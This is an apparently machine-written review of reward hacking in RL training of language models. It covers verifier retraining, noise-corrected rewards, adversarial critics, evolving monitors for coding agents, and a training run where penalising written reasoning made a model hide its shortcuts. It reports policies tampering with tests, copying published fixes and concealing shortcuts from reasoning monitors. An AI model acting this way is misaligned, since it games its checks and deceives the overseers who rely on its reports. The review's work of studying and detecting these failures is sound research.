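HERO needs a fairly accurate rule, an extra model to score every answer, and some tuning of the limits. When the rule marks every answer in a group wrong, standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the narrow limits, and differences in the reward model's scores for those answers would count at full strength. A team should check whether its software divides by the standard deviation in this case.

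### Retraining the verifier alongside the policy

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the verifier at every step so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same weakness. Their verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1. One step of training goes like this:

1. The policy answers each question 16 times. The verifier scores the answers, and GRPO updates the policy.
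2. For each question, a program picks one answer that a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, accepts.
3. A language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. The rule confirms that the result is wrong.
4. The verifier trains on the pair, using the Bradley-Terry loss to score the original above the altered version.

The method uses the answers that Math-Verify accepts as correct examples, because those answers are usually right. In the paper's test, 96% of them were. As a verifier, however, the rule would reject many right answers, since it accepted only 63% of them in the same test.

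When Hong and colleagues kept the verifier fixed, the average reward it gave jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 and accuracy collapsed. The policy averaged 29.2% on five benchmarks after training, down from about 55% before. (The paper gives this average as 38.9%, which doesn't match its own five scores.) With an updated verifier, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy reached 58.0%.

However, training with Math-Verify alone reached 57.5%, about half a point below Cooper, and the gap was similar for a second policy. Updating the verifier clearly prevented a collapse, but Math-Verify, a free program, did nearly as well on these problems. Cooper also requires training a second model and generating wrong answers throughout the run. It would be more valuable where the rule rejects many right answers but rarely accepts wrong ones. If the rule often accepts wrong answers, as Math-Verify can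 with formulas, the verifier would learn from bad examples.

The paper doesn't identify what the policy exploited. The altered answers are complete solutions with wrong endings, so they might not teach a verifier to reject an empty reply. A team could add blank, generic and self-praising answers to the pairs with little extra work.

### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows its verifier's error rates can also adjust the training signal. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards*, as Gupta and Joshi describe. The backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

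$$\hat r = \frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

For a judge with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%, J is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An accepted answer then earns a reward of 1.07 and a rejected one −0.27. Right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. But dividing by J also magnifies random variation in the reward, tenfold if J is 0.1.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. One workable set of weights gives an accepted answer a weight equal to that rate, 0.05 in this example, and a rejected answer that rate minus 1, or −0.95. Right answers then average 0 and wrong ones average −0.75, which is −J, so on average training makes only the wrong answers less likely. The false-positive rate affects how strongly it does so, but the team doesn't need to know that rate. The team can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having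 a small model recheck about 10% of the rule's rejections.

GRPO would cancel a constant shift or scaling of the rewards, so both corrections come after it has compared the answers in a group.

In an experiment where the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over training with a rule. They need little extra, mainly some labelled answers or a small additional verifier.

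These methods assume that the error rates are the same for every question, so they can't correct for wrong reference answers that match the policy's own mistakes, like those in Zhu and Kang's experiments. A correction based on the average error rate rescales the reward on those questions but doesn't reverse it. The forward correction failed in those experiments even with the true error rates.

Nobody has tested either correction against errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Such errors are likely to cause trouble, because a false-positive rate measured before training is no longer accurate once the policy finds a phrase that always earns reward.

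### Training a critic to look for mistakes

RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic) is designed for answers with too many possible faults to check. A biography, for example, is fully correct only if every claim in it is correct. RLAC trains a second language model, the critic, to pick out one claim that is probably wrong, and an outside validator checks only that claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns the reward, and if it is right, the policy does. This trains the critic to find the policy's mistakes and the policy to avoid them.

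Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write eight-sentence biographies, with a program that looks facts up in Wikipedia as the validator. The averages per biography were:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Facts checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
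| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact and needed less than a fifth as many checks. The same program supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the results wouldn't show whether the policy had learned to exploit that program.

A critic that stayed fixed became less useful. In a programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the fixed critic solved 92.1% of problems on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 93.3% for full RLAC, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

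When a smaller policy wrote biographies, training with the fixed critic produced a slightly higher share of correct facts than RLAC, 0.825 against 0.817. This was partly because the policy trained with the fixed critic said less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography against 21.6 for RLAC. Choosing between the two by share alone would therefore favor the less informative policy.

The validator matters most in RLAC. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy's share of correct facts fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after. RLAC also requires training a second model, the critic, and progress can be slow at first because an untrained critic often picks facts that are correct. The method suits work where checking one claim is easy but checking all of them takes a lot of work. It can't help with qualities that no validator can judge, such as whether a story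 is moving.

### Does every fixed reward wear out?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a policy grows more capable, so verifiers have to develop along with policies. The paper studies four ways to reward coding agents, which support this claim unevenly.

The strongest evidence comes from agents fixing bugs in real software, where the reward depends on passing tests. An agent can pass by finding the published fix instead of working one out. Agents did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47.3% of the time, probably because the team had already closed the easiest loopholes.

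The researchers then added a monitor that compares each attempt's commands, file edits and network use with a list of suspicious patterns, and penalises matches. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads new attempts and adds any new tricks to the list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and flagged by the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
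| Passed, and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper calls the unflagged passes clean, but the policy was trained to avoid this monitor's penalties, and any shortcut the monitor missed would count as a clean pass. The improvement may well be real, but confirming it would take a different monitor or people reading a sample of unflagged attempts.

The experiment shows that one fixed reward failed. Without the monitor, clean performance fell sharply late in training while the tests kept passing. The experiment doesn't show that the monitor had to keep changing, because it compared an updated monitor only with no monitor. A third run, using the original list of patterns throughout, would be needed to separate the effect of having a monitor from the effect of updating it.

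The experiment on web pages, however, gives some evidence that a better fixed reward can limit reward hacking. When trained with judges given only code and screenshots, the policy wrote longer and longer code. With a judge that clicked through the page in a browser, it produced better pages, and their length stayed stable. That judge's design doesn't involve updating during training either, so the gain came from the better fixed reward.

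The other two studies don't test the claim, because neither follows a fixed reward as a policy improves. In one, the team trained on users' reactions in 125,528 recorded coding sessions and gained 13.3 points on a private benchmark. In the other, an agent that inspects whole software projects selected better training data than random sampling did.

*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no automated checker can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem doesn't imply that a policy will find a particular checker's errors, or that a checker for sums will ever stop being useful.

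The fixed verifier in *Cooper* and the fixed critic in *RLAC* both became less reliable as the policy trained. Math-Verify was also fixed, yet the policy trained with it improved steadily. This evidence supports planning to revise learned rewards and rewards for open-ended work, but it doesn't establish that every fixed reward fails.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Qwen's monitor checks the agent's actions, which are hard to hide because the agent has to carry them out to benefit from a shortcut. But a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning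 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The share of shortcuts that the reasoning omitted rose from about one in nine to more than one in three, which made the reasoning a worse guide. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The penalty made any text that triggered it less likely. The model could avoid it by giving up the shortcut or by not discussing it, and only the first required a better solution. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

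The same can happen with any detector of reward hacking. Once its output affects the reward, the detector is part of the verifier, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. A drop in detections is then no longer evidence that hacking has declined. It is safer to pause the run when the detector flags hacking, find the cause and repair the task or the judge. If a team penalises what a detector flags, it should keep a second detector out of training, preferably one that relies on different evidence.

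Adding the oracle to the reward has the same drawback, and using it only occasionally may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that alternated a flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten steps let stalled policies slowly improve again. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that the flawed checker rewarded. A real oracle also makes mistakes, and a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to exploit them.
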